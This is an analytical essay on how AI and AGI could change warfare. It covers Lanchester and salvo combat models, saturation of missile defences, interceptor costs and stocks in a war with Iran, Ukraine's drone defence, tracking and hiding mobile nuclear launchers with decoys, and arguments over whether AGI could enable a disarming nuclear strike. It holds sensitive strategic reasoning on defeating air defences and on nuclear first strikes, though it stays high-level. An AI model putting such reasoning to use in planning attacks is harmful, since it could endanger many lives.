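During the First World War the British engineer Frederick Lanchester devised a model of a battle in which both sides aim their fire. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, explains it with a red and a green army. R is the number of red units still fighting, and G is the number of green units. Each red unit destroys r green units per hour, and each green unit destroys g red units per hour. The losses are then:

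dR/dt = −gG and dG/dt = −rR

To find the winner, multiply the first equation by 2rR and the second by 2gG. Both right-hand sides become −2rgRG. The left-hand sides are now the rates at which rR² and gG² change, so these two quantities always fall together, and the difference between them stays the same throughout the battle:

rR² − gG² = constant

If rR² is larger at the start, green runs out of units first and red wins. MacKay calls rR² and gG² the fighting strengths of the two sides. Strength grows in proportion to effectiveness but with the square of the number of units, because an extra unit both adds to its own side's fire and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

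### 300 good aircraft against 950 cheap ones

RAND's researchers apply the law to an imagined air battle. One side has 300 autonomous fighters, each nine times as lethal as an enemy aircraft, and the other has 950 cheaper ones. The better force has a strength of 9 × 300² = 810,000, and the larger force has 950² = 902,500. The difference is 92,500, so the larger force has √92,500, or about 304, aircraft left when all 300 of the better fighters have been destroyed.

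The winner loses 646 aircraft to destroy 300, but its losses may still cost less than the loser's. If each of the better aircraft costs 4.7 times as much as one of the winner's, the winner's whole force of 950 costs as much as 202 of the better aircraft, and the 646 it loses cost as much as 137. However, that price ratio compares a robotic aircraft with a crewed one, and in this battle both sides have removed their pilots. If the better aircraft also became cheaper and the ratio fell below about 3.2, the larger force would cost more than the smaller one.

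The ninefold advantage comes from the Second World War, when Germany's Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, was roughly nine times as lethal as the propeller-driven American P-51D Mustang. By the square law, the Americans needed only three times as many aircraft to cancel that advantage, since 3² = 9, which they had. But the war was not a clean test of the law, because Germany was short of fuel and trained pilots, and American pilots often attacked the jets as they took off or landed.

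RAND's researchers suggest that nine to one is probably about the largest quality advantage a side can gain against a sophisticated opponent. For the same money, an air force could buy 4.7 times as many of the cheaper aircraft, enough to overcome a quality advantage of up to 22 to one. An earlier RAND analysis, discussed in The Strategist's *Geek of the week*, gave one side an advantage of 27 to one, which the other side would need more than five times as many aircraft to beat. If AGI let one side fly and fight far better than an opponent with ordinary software, its advantage might exceed nine to one, and the larger number of cheaper aircraft might not be enough.

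Good weapons can also make a cheap aircraft much better. In tests in Nevada between 1974 and 1978, American pilots in small, simple F-5E fighters fought mock battles against the advanced F-15 and F-14. Missiles that could attack from any direction let them destroy many of the more expensive aircraft. The US Air Force later bought a mixture of F-15s and cheaper F-16s. AI could also narrow the gap between cheap and expensive aircraft, because an air force can put equally good software in its cheapest aircraft if their computers can run it.

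### When the assumptions fail

In Lanchester's model, every unit can fire at every enemy unit throughout the battle, and neither side hides behind terrain or achieves surprise. If these conditions do not hold, the same 950 aircraft can lose.

| How the battle goes | Winner | Aircraft left |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,250 aircraft fight at once | The 950 | 304 |
| The 950 arrive in two equal waves | The 300 | 200 |
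| The aircraft fight in one-on-one duels | The 300 | 194 |

The second row follows from a calculation MacKay uses to explain why commanders should almost never divide their forces. The first 475 aircraft have a strength of only 475², or about 226,000. The better force beats them, has 255 aircraft left, and then beats the second wave.

In one-on-one duels, the larger side's extra aircraft cannot fight until others have fallen. Each of the better aircraft destroys nine opponents on average before it falls, so the better side loses about 106 aircraft in destroying 950 opponents. A side's strength then grows only in proportion to its numbers. This is Lanchester's linear law, which also describes artillery firing blindly into an area, because a larger force in that area gives the enemy more to hit. Under the linear law, the cheaper side would need nine times as many aircraft as the better side,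 or 2,700.

MacKay describes another case, in which a few excellent units face a great many poor ones. The smaller force finds targets everywhere, but most of the larger force cannot get into position to fire. By his formula, the smaller force would fall from 300 aircraft to 150 while the larger force fell from 950 to about 230. The smaller force would then win the rest of the battle even under the square law.

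The square law has little historical support. MacKay notes that it fits the records of the tank battle of Kursk and the Ardennes campaign rather poorly. In the Battle of Britain, the Pacific war and the Korean War, air forces did not gain the tactical advantage Lanchester predicted from massing their aircraft. RAND's threefold ratio is therefore close to the best case for the larger force.

A well-coordinated swarm might come closer to that best case than human pilots did in 1940, when they lost sight of each other, attacked the same enemy twice and arrived late. Drones that shared target data and arrived together would meet more of Lanchester's conditions, at least until an enemy jammed their links. AI could therefore increase the advantage of numbers without improving any single aircraft, though no war has tested this yet.

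### Missile salvos

Warships with missiles fight in short, violent exchanges. Lanchester's steady stream of losses describes these badly, and he also left out the defender's ability to shoot down what the attacker fires. Wayne Hughes, a retired American naval officer, therefore proposed a different model in *A salvo model of warships in missile combat* (1995). When fleet A fires at fleet B, the loss is:

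ships lost by B = (αA − zB) / x

A is the number of attacking ships and B is the number of defending ships. Each attacker fires α well-aimed missiles, each defender can stop z of them, and x hits put a ship out of action. If the defenders can stop all the missiles, they lose nothing.

Cowden's *Distributed Maritime Operations* works through a battle between two equal fleets of six ships. Each ship fires eight missiles, can stop six incoming ones and is out of action after 2.64 hits. Each fleet therefore fires 48 missiles and stops 36, and the remaining 12 put 4.55 ships out of action on each side. If one fleet's missiles arrive before the other has fired, the second fleet has only 1.45 ships left to fire back. The first fleet can stop 36 missiles, so it stops all of the 12 or so that those ships fire.

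A small improvement in defence can greatly reduce a fleet's losses. If each ship can divert one more missile with a decoy, the fleet stops 42 missiles instead of 36 and its losses fall by half. If each ship can divert two more, the fleet has no losses. An AI that slightly improved either the ships' defences or the attack could therefore decide an evenly matched battle.

The model also supports concentrating a fleet's fire. If a fleet splits into two groups of three ships and the enemy finds one group first, 30 missiles get through to that group, enough to disable eleven ships, while the group's own 24 missiles all fail. Splitting up helps only if the enemy fires at one group while both groups fire back, which requires good communications.

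Cowden warns that the equations are for analysis and cannot predict a particular battle. At Midway in 1942, six bombs sank four aircraft carriers, but at Okinawa in 1945 five kamikaze aircraft failed to sink a single destroyer.

### Saturation

Hughes subtracts the number of weapons the defence stops from the number fired, which shows why attackers fire many at once. If a defence can stop at most 80 weapons, 20 get through when the attacker fires 100, and 120 get through when the attacker fires 200. Doubling the number fired produces six times as many hits. If the defence instead stopped 80 per cent of the weapons however many were fired, doubling the number would only double the hits, from 20 to 40.

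| Weapons fired | Get past a defence that can stop 80 | Get past a defence that stops 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 10 |
| 100 | 20 | 20 |
| 200 | 120 | 40 |
| 400 | 320 | 80 |

Real defences resemble the right-hand column while they have time and ammunition, and the middle column once either runs out. A radar can guide only so many interceptors at once, and a launcher has to reload. An attacker who knows the limit will save up weapons and fire them together. An interception rate of 80 per cent against one attack is therefore a poor guide to the rate against a larger one.

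### Missiles and drones in the war with Iran

Iran fired more than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles in the first four days of the war, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*. That is about 625 a day. Russian attacks on Ukraine have routinely reached 700 a day, a level that CSIS thinks Iran managed for perhaps two or three days.

The Gulf states took much of the fire. They faced at least 1,372 missile attacks and more than 4,415 drone attacks in the first month, according to an NBC News count cited by Breaking Defense (2026). Popular Information's *Iran War cost methodology, 120-day edition* reports that Iran had fired 2,367 missiles at all its enemies by day 120, 2,308 of them ballistic.

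The defences stopped more than 90 per cent of the incoming weapons, according to an estimate by JINSA, a pro-Israel security think tank in Washington, reported by Fox News. Casualties in the Gulf states were fairly low, though some attacks badly damaged American bases. Within weeks, the White House said that Iran's attacks had fallen by about 90 per cent. American and Israeli aircraft were bombing Iran's forces throughout, so the defences did not have to stop the whole Iranian arsenal.

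In the Iran war, the United States used up interceptors much faster than industry could replace them. CSIS estimated in April that US forces had fired up to 1,430 of their 2,330 Patriot interceptors and up to 290 of their 360 THAADs, which stop ballistic missiles at higher altitudes (Libertarian Institute, *US Used Over Half of Its Advanced Missile Interceptors*, 2026). By July fewer than 1,000 Patriots were left, according to CSIS's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, and a think tank estimated that the stockpile had fallen by about 65% (ABC News, *US stockpile of Patriot interceptors diminished by some 65%, think tank estimates*, 2026). In September the Congressional Budget Office found that the war had cost about $38 billion and used up two-thirds of American missile interceptors (Oliverio, *Iran war has cost $38 billion, depleted two-thirds of US missile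 interceptors*, 2026).

The THAAD figures are less certain. The upper estimate in April was that 290 of 360 interceptors had been used, which would have left 70, but CSIS put the July stock at about 250. New production cannot explain the difference, because CSIS's *Iran War Cost Estimate Update* notes that the last delivery was in August 2023 and the next were due by April 2027. Either the upper estimate was far too high or the original stock was larger than CSIS thought. Such estimates depend on guesses about whose forces shot down which drones and missiles. For its cost calculations, CSIS's *The War May Be Ending. What Did Epic Fury Cost?* assumed that American forces stopped between 40 and 60 per cent of those incoming.

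Attackers can run out of weapons too. In the twelve-day war of June 2025, Iran fired 574 medium-range ballistic missiles at Israel, between a third and a half of its stock, according to JINSA (2025). The United States used 14 per cent of its THAAD interceptors to help stop them. The side that runs out first has to accept more hits or fire less, even if all its weapons work.

### What each side pays

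A THAAD interceptor costs about $13 million, according to *Report Estimates US Used $1.25 Billion Worth of THAAD Interceptors*. A modern Patriot interceptor costs around $4 million, and most public estimates put the cost of a Shahed-type drone between $20,000 and $50,000. The cost-exchange ratio is the defender's cost of stopping an attack divided by the attacker's cost of making it. The table assumes one interceptor per target, $35,000 per drone and, purely for illustration, $2 million per ballistic missile.

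| Interceptor | Target | Cost-exchange ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot, $4 million | Shahed-type drone, $35,000 | 114 |
| THAAD, $13 million | Medium-range ballistic missile, $2 million | 6.5 |
| Interceptor drone, $3,000 | Shahed-type drone, $35,000 | 0.09 |

Firing a Patriot that costs 114 times as much as the drone it targets can still be sensible if the drone would otherwise destroy a radar worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A rich country can also afford a bad cost ratio against a poor one for a long time. At $4 million each, 1,430 Patriots cost $5.7 billion, about 15 per cent of the Congressional Budget Office's estimate of the war's cost so far. But even with enough money, replacing Patriots takes time, and any fired at drones are unavailable to stop ballistic missiles.

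The United States also paid high prices for its own attacks. It had fired 13,629 strike munitions by the ceasefire, and its long-range missiles were expensive. The LUCAS, an American copy of the Shahed drone, was a cheap alternative but was not yet in serial production.

### Cheaper ways to stop a drone

Ukraine has answered the cost problem mainly with interceptor drones. Vernon's *Imagining the Drone Air Force* describes small racing-style drones that cost a few thousand dollars at most and ram their targets or explode beside them. Their usual targets are attack and reconnaissance drones costing $30,000 to $200,000, so a defender who needs five interceptors to destroy one can still spend less than the target cost. However, the interceptors have a short range, and fast targets may outrun them.

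Guns are also cheap to fire, but they reach only a few kilometres, so a country needs a great many to protect all its cities and power stations. Nets over roads and gun positions stop small drones by tangling them or making them explode too early, but nets are of little use against a Geran with a large warhead.

Jamming has the best cost-exchange ratio of any defence against drones, because one jammer can stop many drones without firing anything. Most drones in Ukraine were still vulnerable to jamming when Scharre (2024) wrote *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*. But if a $100 guidance module lets a drone keep working while jammed, the defender may have to spend thousands of dollars on an interceptor instead.

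Lasers use only electricity for each shot. Israel reportedly sent one to the United Arab Emirates during the war with Iran. But a laser has to hold its beam on one drone at a time, which limits how many it can stop. For example, a laser that needs five seconds per drone and reaches five kilometres could destroy 20 propeller drones arriving together at 180 kilometres an hour, because they would be in range for 100 seconds. It could destroy only seven jet-powered drones arriving together at 500 kilometres an hour, which would be in range for 36 seconds. Cloud and dust reduce these numbers.

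### Ukraine's 80 per cent

Fast, jet-powered drones are now the main problem for Ukraine's air defence. Drapatyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, says it stops between 95 and 100 per cent of the older propeller-driven Shaheds, depending on the weather. In December he put the figure for jet-powered drones at 80 per cent, up from about 55 per cent in September, Fenbert reports. These are the defender's own figures, but Drapatyi had little reason to make the situation sound good, and he called the remaining 20 per cent "a bloody awful situation".

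Ukraine's higher interception rate does not mean that fewer drones get through. Russia launched 2,730 jet-powered drones in September, and Ukraine stopped 55 per cent of them, so about 1,230 got past the defences. If Russia launched the 6,500 that it was on course for in November and Ukraine stopped 80 per cent, Ukraine would have shot down more than three times as many as in September, but about 1,300 would still have got past.

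Ukraine has cheap ways to stop slow drones, but it still stops many of the fast ones with crewed jets and expensive missiles. According to Drapatyi, F-16 fighters shoot down 40 per cent of the jet-powered drones, and they are short of air-to-air missiles. If he meant 40 per cent of those that Ukraine destroys, losing the F-16s would cut the overall interception rate from 80 per cent to 48 per cent until other weapons took over.

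### Whether AGI helps the attacker or the defender

An attacker chooses the time, the place and the mix of weapons. An AGI could study how a defence responded to earlier attacks, estimate how many interceptors are left at each site and send the next wave where there are fewest. It could also time slow drones and fast missiles to arrive together. Human planners already do this, but an AGI could do it every night for hundreds of targets.

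A defender could use AGI to waste fewer interceptors. Many air defences fire two interceptors at each incoming missile without waiting to see whether the first has hit. If each interceptor succeeds 80 per cent of the time, two give a 96 per cent chance of stopping the missile. Firing the second only after the first misses gives the same 96 per cent chance but uses an average of 1.2 interceptors instead of two. Against 100 missiles, that saves 80 interceptors on average. A crew can wait only if it detects the missile early enough and can quickly tell that the first shot has failed. Better software can help with both, but a fast missile may leave no time for a second shot.

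AGI could also choose the cheapest weapon that would stop each target, using guns and interceptor drones against slow drones and saving Patriot missiles for ballistic missiles. It could steer the interceptor drones itself, so a country would no longer need thousands of skilled pilots.

AGI would probably help the defender more than the attacker when the threat is slow drones. Interceptors for them are cheap and plentiful, and the harder part is directing each one to the right target in time, which software does well. AGI would help the defender less against ballistic missiles, because interceptors run short and better planning cannot replace them. An attacker with a large stock of missiles and good information about the defences could gain more from AGI than the defender.

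Smarter attack drones might also undermine cheap defences. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026) simulated one swarm attacking another. When the defenders' weapons had less than a certain range, the attackers fought as if there were 10 to 100 times as many of them. According to the paper, this threshold probably depends on the distance at which the attackers start to dodge. The result applies only to the simulated scenario, but it suggests that interceptors that have to ram their targets could suddenly become much less effective once attack drones learned to avoid them.

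### From Ukraine to the Pacific

Most of the enthusiasm for cheap drones comes from the war in Ukraine. Justin Bronk, an air-power specialist at the British think tank RUSI, doubts that the lessons of that war apply to one between the United States and China. His *America's Drone Delusion* (2025) points out that small drones succeed in Ukraine under particular conditions. Two land armies face each other along a thinly held front of more than 600 miles. Neither controls the air, and both lost much of their armour early in the war. A war over Taiwan would instead depend on aircraft, warships and long-range missiles.

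Bronk adds that many Western drones, especially those from start-ups, failed in Ukraine because of jamming and harsh conditions. China has the world's largest drone industry, yet it has prioritised crewed aircraft, large warships and missiles. He argues that if the United States spends too much on drones, it could lose its remaining advantage in the advanced air and naval forces that would decide such a war.

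*Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* (Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) concludes more hopefully that large numbers of uncrewed systems, each far cheaper than today's weapons but good enough for its part of the mission, could help the United States deter or defeat a major power that has larger forces. An article in War on the Rocks gives a reason why quality alone may not be enough. China can field more combat aircraft than the US Air Force, and their missiles have a longer range. American pilots could therefore come under fire before they could shoot back, which is the worst position to be in according to Hughes's model.

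The two sides are partly talking about different machines. Bronk is most convincing about quadcopters, which cannot cross an ocean, while his opponents also mean jet-powered drones that carry missiles. These larger drones save less money, since a J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as the Valkyrie-like fighter in RAND's estimate, a much smaller gap than the one between a Patriot and a Shahed. Montgomery, Sharp and Hacker (2024) describe the American plans as a bet that smaller, cheaper and more numerous systems are critical to stopping China.

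The war with Iran, which began after Bronk wrote, partly supports his argument. Iran's drones did much of their damage at short range, across the Gulf. But the war showed that a weaker country can force a superpower to use up a large share of its interceptors in a few months. CSIS warns that the shortage leaves the United States less ready for a war with China in the near to medium term.

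## Finding and hiding forces, including nuclear forces

An armed force has to find a target before it can destroy it. In a war over Taiwan, American soldiers and marines might fire missiles at Chinese ships from trucks on Pacific islands, and the trucks would survive only as long as China could not find them. *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific* (Wermeling, 2026) treats their survival as an open question. Russia and China also keep some of their nuclear missiles on trucks, and several countries keep theirs on submarines. If AGI made such weapons easy to find, it could upset both the conventional and the nuclear balance.

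### How weak signals add up

A missile truck leaves many small traces. Radar satellites can detect it through cloud, its crew's radios and phones emit signals, and roadside cameras may record its number plate. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2016) pointed out that police tools such as number-plate readers and devices that imitate phone masts could track the technicians a missile force depends on.

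One such trace is weak evidence, but several independent traces can be strong evidence together. If one vehicle in 100 is a launcher and each trace doubles the odds that a particular vehicle is one, a single trace raises the probability from 1 per cent to about 2 per cent, while ten raise it to about 91 per cent.

Software might be able to gather ten clues about each of several thousand vehicles, which human analysts cannot do. According to *AI and ISR*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, pattern-recognition systems can continuously compare radar images, sounds and radio emissions, a job that used to take weeks. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told the non-profit 80,000 Hours that the United States probably already collects more data on mobile launchers than its analysts can process. AI could therefore improve the search for launchers even without more satellites.

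Seeing a mobile launcher often matters as much as recognising it reliably. A launcher that drives at 60 kilometres an hour can be anywhere within a circle of about 314 square kilometres after ten minutes, and within one of about 11,300 square kilometres after an hour. Roads and terrain rule out much of that area, but a sensor that returns every ten minutes instead of every hour still has only roughly one thirty-sixth as much ground to search. The crew can offset some of this advantage by driving faster, since doubling the speed quadruples the area.

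Watching a large country this closely is expensive. *Hide and Seek*, a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimated that tracking mobile launchers with space radar would take at least 50 satellites and a few hundred billion dollars. It also found that cheap countermeasures, some already available, could defeat such a system. If AGI made satellites ten times cheaper, cost would no longer be an obstacle, but the countermeasures could still defeat the system.

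### 100 launchers among 10,000 objects

Suppose a region contains 10,000 objects that could be missile launchers, of which 100 are real and 9,900 are decoys and civilian vehicles. A detector that flags 95 per cent of the real launchers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everything else produces 95 correct alarms and 495 false ones. An attacker who fired a missile at every alarm would use 590 missiles and still leave five launchers intact.

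More sensors of the same quality can improve this a great deal if their errors are independent. The result depends on how many of them must agree.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Real launchers flagged, out of 100 | False alarms, out of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 95 | 495 |
| Two sensors, both agree | 90 | 25 |
| Two sensors, either one is enough | 99.8 | 965 |
| Three sensors, at least two agree | 99.3 | 72 |

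The last rule finds nearly all the launchers with few false alarms, even though each sensor is mediocre on its own. This result is the best argument for expecting AI to help the side that searches.

Good decoys cause many more false alarms because they fool several sensors at once. If 1,000 of the 9,900 other objects looked exactly like launchers to all three sensors, the same rule would flag 993 of them. The attacker would then have more than 1,150 alarms, and fewer than one in eleven would be real. But such decoys are hard to make. A plywood truck may fool a camera but not a radar or a heat sensor, so each new kind of sensor makes a convincing decoy more expensive.

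In a conventional war, destroying 95 launchers out of 100 would be a great success if the attacker could afford the missiles it used. But if the launchers carried nuclear weapons, the five that survived could destroy five or more cities.

### Machines that run deception

The side that hides can use AI too. Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, proposed the name "fog of war machines" for AI systems that plan deception. They argued that deception has played a limited part in war because people organised it haphazardly. In the Second World War, for example, British planners convinced Germany that the Allies would land near Calais instead of in Normandy, but their methods were improvised. Commanders also disliked risking troops and equipment on a trick that might fail.

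Software could run deception continuously. According to ScienceBlog, the 2026 RAND study describes systems that would direct physical and electronic decoys, generate false radio traffic and move troops when no satellite was overhead. They would also let the enemy see selected real forces to increase the confusion. If a satellite were due over a missile unit in twenty minutes, for example, the software could keep most of the real launchers under cover and send decoys down an open road with one real launcher among them. An analyst who recognised the real launcher might then assume the decoys were real too.

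A hider could improve its fakes with the method behind deepfakes, in which one program produces fakes, another tries to detect them, and each learns from the other. Geist and Blumenthal suggest that this method could produce false sensor signatures of military equipment. A hider could also try to make the enemy's sensors collect data that make no sense, so that the enemy learns only that something is there.

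The hider knows where its own forces are and can study them as closely as it likes, while the finder has to learn from incomplete data, some of which the hider has planted. But the hider usually cannot check whether a trick has worked. If the enemy has recognized the decoys, they may even help it rule out locations for the real launchers. AI is also easy to fool in both roles. The Australian Department of Defence's *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles* judges that AI is better and much faster than people at finding hidden things in a cluttered scene, but that this ability is not robust.

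Hiding is easiest for a force that can stay still. A missile truck can wait under a bridge until its crew has orders to fire, and a submarine can stay submerged for months. Tanks, however, have to cross open ground to attack, and decoys can't attack in their place. The political scientist James Fearon therefore expects better surveillance and targeting to favour the defender in land warfare. His chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025).

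A RAND study by Burdette and colleagues advises the American military to use AI for deception as well as for larger numbers of weapons. Nobody has yet shown in public that a fog-of-war machine can beat a modern surveillance network, so the case for it rests on reasoning and on past deceptions planned by people.

### How much a worst-case result proves

Part of that reasoning is mathematical, because software following several vehicles has to decide which sightings belong to the same vehicle. If three satellites each photograph the same 20 trucks, there are about 6 × 10³⁶ ways to match the trucks across the three pictures. A standard method quickly finds the best match between two pictures, but with three or more the general problem is NP-hard, which means no known method is guaranteed to solve every large case in a reasonable time. RAND's researchers conclude that no amount of computing power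 guarantees an answer soon enough to be useful.

This result is limited because it concerns the worst case. Planning delivery van routes is also NP-hard, but companies do it every day because they accept routes that are close to the best, and most real sets of addresses are far from the worst case. Assigning drones to targets belongs to the same class of problems, and ordinary software does it well. Matching trucks from one satellite pass to the next is easy if the trucks are far apart and a satellite passes every minute.

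In war, unlike parcel delivery, an opponent can deliberately make the problem harder. The hider can bunch vehicles together, make their paths cross and add decoys until the approximate methods fail. Geist and Blumenthal note that some analysts consider the usual methods unsound even with good data, which would give the hider flaws to exploit. They wrote this in 2019, and an AGI might design better methods. The hider would also have to know a lot about the finder's software, which is secret, to exploit a flaw reliably.

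A stronger argument for the hider holds however much computing power the finder has. Suppose a launcher and a decoy that looks exactly like it drive into a tunnel, and both come out. Pictures cannot show which vehicle is the launcher, so no computer can work it out from them. After ten such tunnels, with a different pair in each, there are 1,024 possible arrangements. The finder needs new information, perhaps from a spy or from a sensor that can tell the vehicles apart by weight.

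In a 2023 book that Fearon cites, Edward Geist of RAND argues that the calculations needed for a perfect nuclear first strike may be beyond any computer. Winter-Levy said he did not know if he would go that far. Geist also helped write the 2026 RAND study, so these sources are less independent than they look. The limit on information seems to hold, but how much it protects a real missile force depends on the quality of its decoys and of the enemy's sensors.

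### What a disarming strike would have to do

A second-strike force consists of nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and be used to retaliate. An enemy that attacks a country with such a force risks losing its own cities. Strategists call an attack that destroys the whole force a "splendid first strike".

Such an attack would have to be completed within minutes. The attacker would have to locate every submarine on patrol and every mobile launcher, and track them until its weapons arrived. It would have to destroy them, along with the missile silos and bombers, before the victim's leaders could launch on warning, which means firing while the incoming missiles are still in the air. It would probably also try to disrupt the victim's command network. Its defences would then have to stop any missile the victim still managed to fire.

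Submarines are the hardest forces to find. Radar barely penetrates seawater, so navies mostly listen for them, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with each other underwater. AI could combine faint sounds with small disturbances in the Earth's magnetic field and with wakes that a radar satellite might detect on the surface. Underwater drones could then follow any submarine detected. Winter-Levy doubts that this would be enough, because most such drones have little endurance and cannot communicate covertly over long distances. Navies can also broadcast recordings of submarines as decoys. Russia and China keep their submarines close to home, where their own forces can protect them.

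Mobile launchers are easier to find but still a serious problem for an attacker. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (2007), the Chinese scholar Li concluded that China's DF-31 missiles were not certain to survive an American nuclear attack, given the size of the American arsenal. He also doubted that space radar could track them persistently. Thomas MacDonald studied how several kinds of sensor could work together to follow mobile missiles. In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, he writes that simple changes in how crews operate can easily protect the missiles today, and that technical countermeasures could do so into the near future.

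Silos do not move, so the attacker knows where they are. Destroying the missiles inside takes accuracy and speed, because the defender can launch them before the attacker's missiles arrive.

The command network might be more vulnerable to AGI than the weapons are. An AGI could look for flaws in the network's software and use them to delay an order to retaliate, which would give the attacker more time to find submarines. But the American network has more than 150 separate systems, and countries keep the most sensitive parts disconnected from outside networks. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, says that an AGI would have no reliable way to reach these isolated parts. The Stuxnet malware did reach isolated computers at an Iranian nuclear plant, probably on a USB stick. But its makers could test it on similar machines, whereas nobody can rehearse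 an attack on a rival's real command network without risking a war.

Even a successful attack on the command network might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions to follow if an attack has destroyed the government. During the Cold War the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead.

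### How many warheads would survive

Suppose a country has 200 warheads and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each. On average two survive. If the attacks succeed or fail independently, the chance that none survives is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent.

| Chance of destroying each warhead | Average number left out of 200 | Chance that none is left |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | Less than one in a billion |
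| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 99.99% | 0.02 | 98% |

Even 99 per cent is hard to reach, because the attacker has to find, track, hit and destroy each warhead. If each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time, all four succeed only 96 per cent of the time, and about eight warheads survive.

Missile defence can stop some of the warheads that an attack fails to destroy. If two warheads survive on average and the defence stops 80 per cent of those the victim fires, the chance that none gets through rises from 13 to 67 per cent. The attacker would still have a one-in-three chance of losing at least one city.

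The assumption of independence can mislead in either direction. Warheads on the same submarine survive or are destroyed together. If the 200 warheads were spread evenly over ten submarines at sea, and the attacker had a 99 per cent chance of sinking each submarine, the average number left would still be two. But the chance that none was left would rise to 90 per cent, and in the other 10 per cent of cases at least 20 warheads would survive. A single error in the attacker's software, however, could cause the attacker to miss a whole class of submarines.

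Small arsenals are much more exposed than large ones. If a country had 20 separate warheads instead of 200, an attack with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one would have an 82 per cent chance of destroying them all. Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines and usually has only one submarine on patrol, so an enemy might have to find just that one. AGI could therefore endanger some smaller nuclear forces well before it endangered Russia's.

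### The case that AGI could undermine deterrence

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expects AGI to automate AI research and quickly produce superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. He writes that the resulting military advantage would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents" (quoted in Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*). Better sensors would find nuclear weapons, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang likewise compare the only country with superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

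*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes a more detailed case that doesn't depend on superintelligence. Pimpale argues that a disarming strike has always been physically possible but far too expensive. He thinks AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to about a tenth by the mid-2030s. The leading country could then afford fleets of satellites to search the oceans with radar and lasers, underwater drones to follow what they found, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

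Pimpale also expects the moral obstacle to attacking silos to shrink. Cold War missiles were so inaccurate that they needed very powerful warheads to destroy a silo, and the fallout would have killed millions. More accurate missiles could use much smaller warheads. He estimates that an attack might then kill tens of thousands, a death toll he considers within the range of wars countries are willing to start.

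The physical limits of the sensors weaken this argument. By Pimpale's own account, radar detects a submarine's wake only in certain conditions, and lasers need clear weather and a submarine within 200 metres of the surface. Both reveal a position only briefly, so the plan depends on underwater drones that do not yet exist in the necessary form. The cost argument also works only while the other side's costs stay high. Pimpale imagines that interceptors fall from $10 million to $100,000 each while a missile still costs $1 million. If each missile released ten cheap decoys that the defence could not tell from the warhead, stopping it would take 11 interceptors, or $1.1 million, and the defence would lose its cost advantage.

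He is more convincing when he says that a lead could become too large for a rival to offset by building more of the same weapons. A country that paid ten times as much as its rival for every missile and submarine would eventually run out of money.

### The case that it could not

Weisiger thinks it "almost impossible" to imagine rational leaders attempting a disarming strike. His reasons are that hiding nuclear weapons is easier than finding them, that launching them is easier than stopping them, and that a single hit could be intolerable. The first two are true today, but Aschenbrenner and Pimpale expect AI to change both, so those two reasons cannot settle the dispute on their own.

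Fearon doubts that an AGI could reliably estimate its chance of success in a disarming strike. The strike would depend on thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody could test it in advance. The attacker would get only one attempt, so it could not learn from failures the way an airline improves its schedule after each bad day. An AGI could simulate the attack a million times, but every simulation might contain the same wrong guess about how the enemy hides its submarines. A president told that the chance of success was 99 per cent would have no good way to check the figure.

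The targeted state would also have time to respond, often without AI of its own. It could add decoys, disperse its launchers or disconnect more of its systems from outside networks. Even perfect missile defence would leave other ways to deliver a nuclear weapon. Russia, for example, is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to travel thousands of kilometres underwater. Tom Stefanick, whom Winter-Levy cites, expects ballistic missile submarines to remain reliable second-strike forces for at least 20 years.

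Much of this depends on how quickly each side adapts. Winter-Levy argues that a dangerous window opens if AI progress turns into a military advantage faster than other countries respond. Such a window opened from the 1960s to the 1980s, when the United States was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than its own and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic. According to Winter-Levy, the advantage was never large enough for a splendid first strike.

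An AGI breakthrough could open such a window unnoticed. A rival can watch a country build satellites or interceptors, but it may not notice that the country's software has become better at analyzing data it already collects. This would be the most dangerous kind of advantage for the rival, which would not know it had to respond. It would be less useful for blackmail, because making the threat would require revealing the advantage, and the rival could then move its weapons or change its procedures.

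The two camps also disagree about how complete a strike would have to be. Many academics hold that destroying 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons would be pointless, because the remaining 10 per cent could still devastate the United States. On this view, AGI would matter only if it made a strike almost perfect. American policy, however, has long favoured "damage limitation", on the view that losing twenty cities is far worse than losing two. If leaders believe this, being able to destroy 95 per cent of an enemy's weapons rather than 80 per cent could make them bolder in a crisis, even though the enemy would still not be disarmed.

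Whether they would act on such a belief is uncertain. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 but did not attack the Soviet Union. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official who wrote an article on AI and deterrence with Winter-Levy, asked whether a president would believe an AI that claimed to know where all of China's nuclear weapons were. A president might believe it after years of correct forecasts, but correct forecasts about the weather or elections would not prove that the AI had distinguished China's real weapons from decoys.

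On present evidence, those who doubt that AI would make a disarming strike possible have the better case when the target is a large, varied arsenal such as Russia's, because the strike fails if any part of it fails. Their case is weaker for small arsenals, or if AI advances faster than governments can respond.

### The danger of feeling vulnerable

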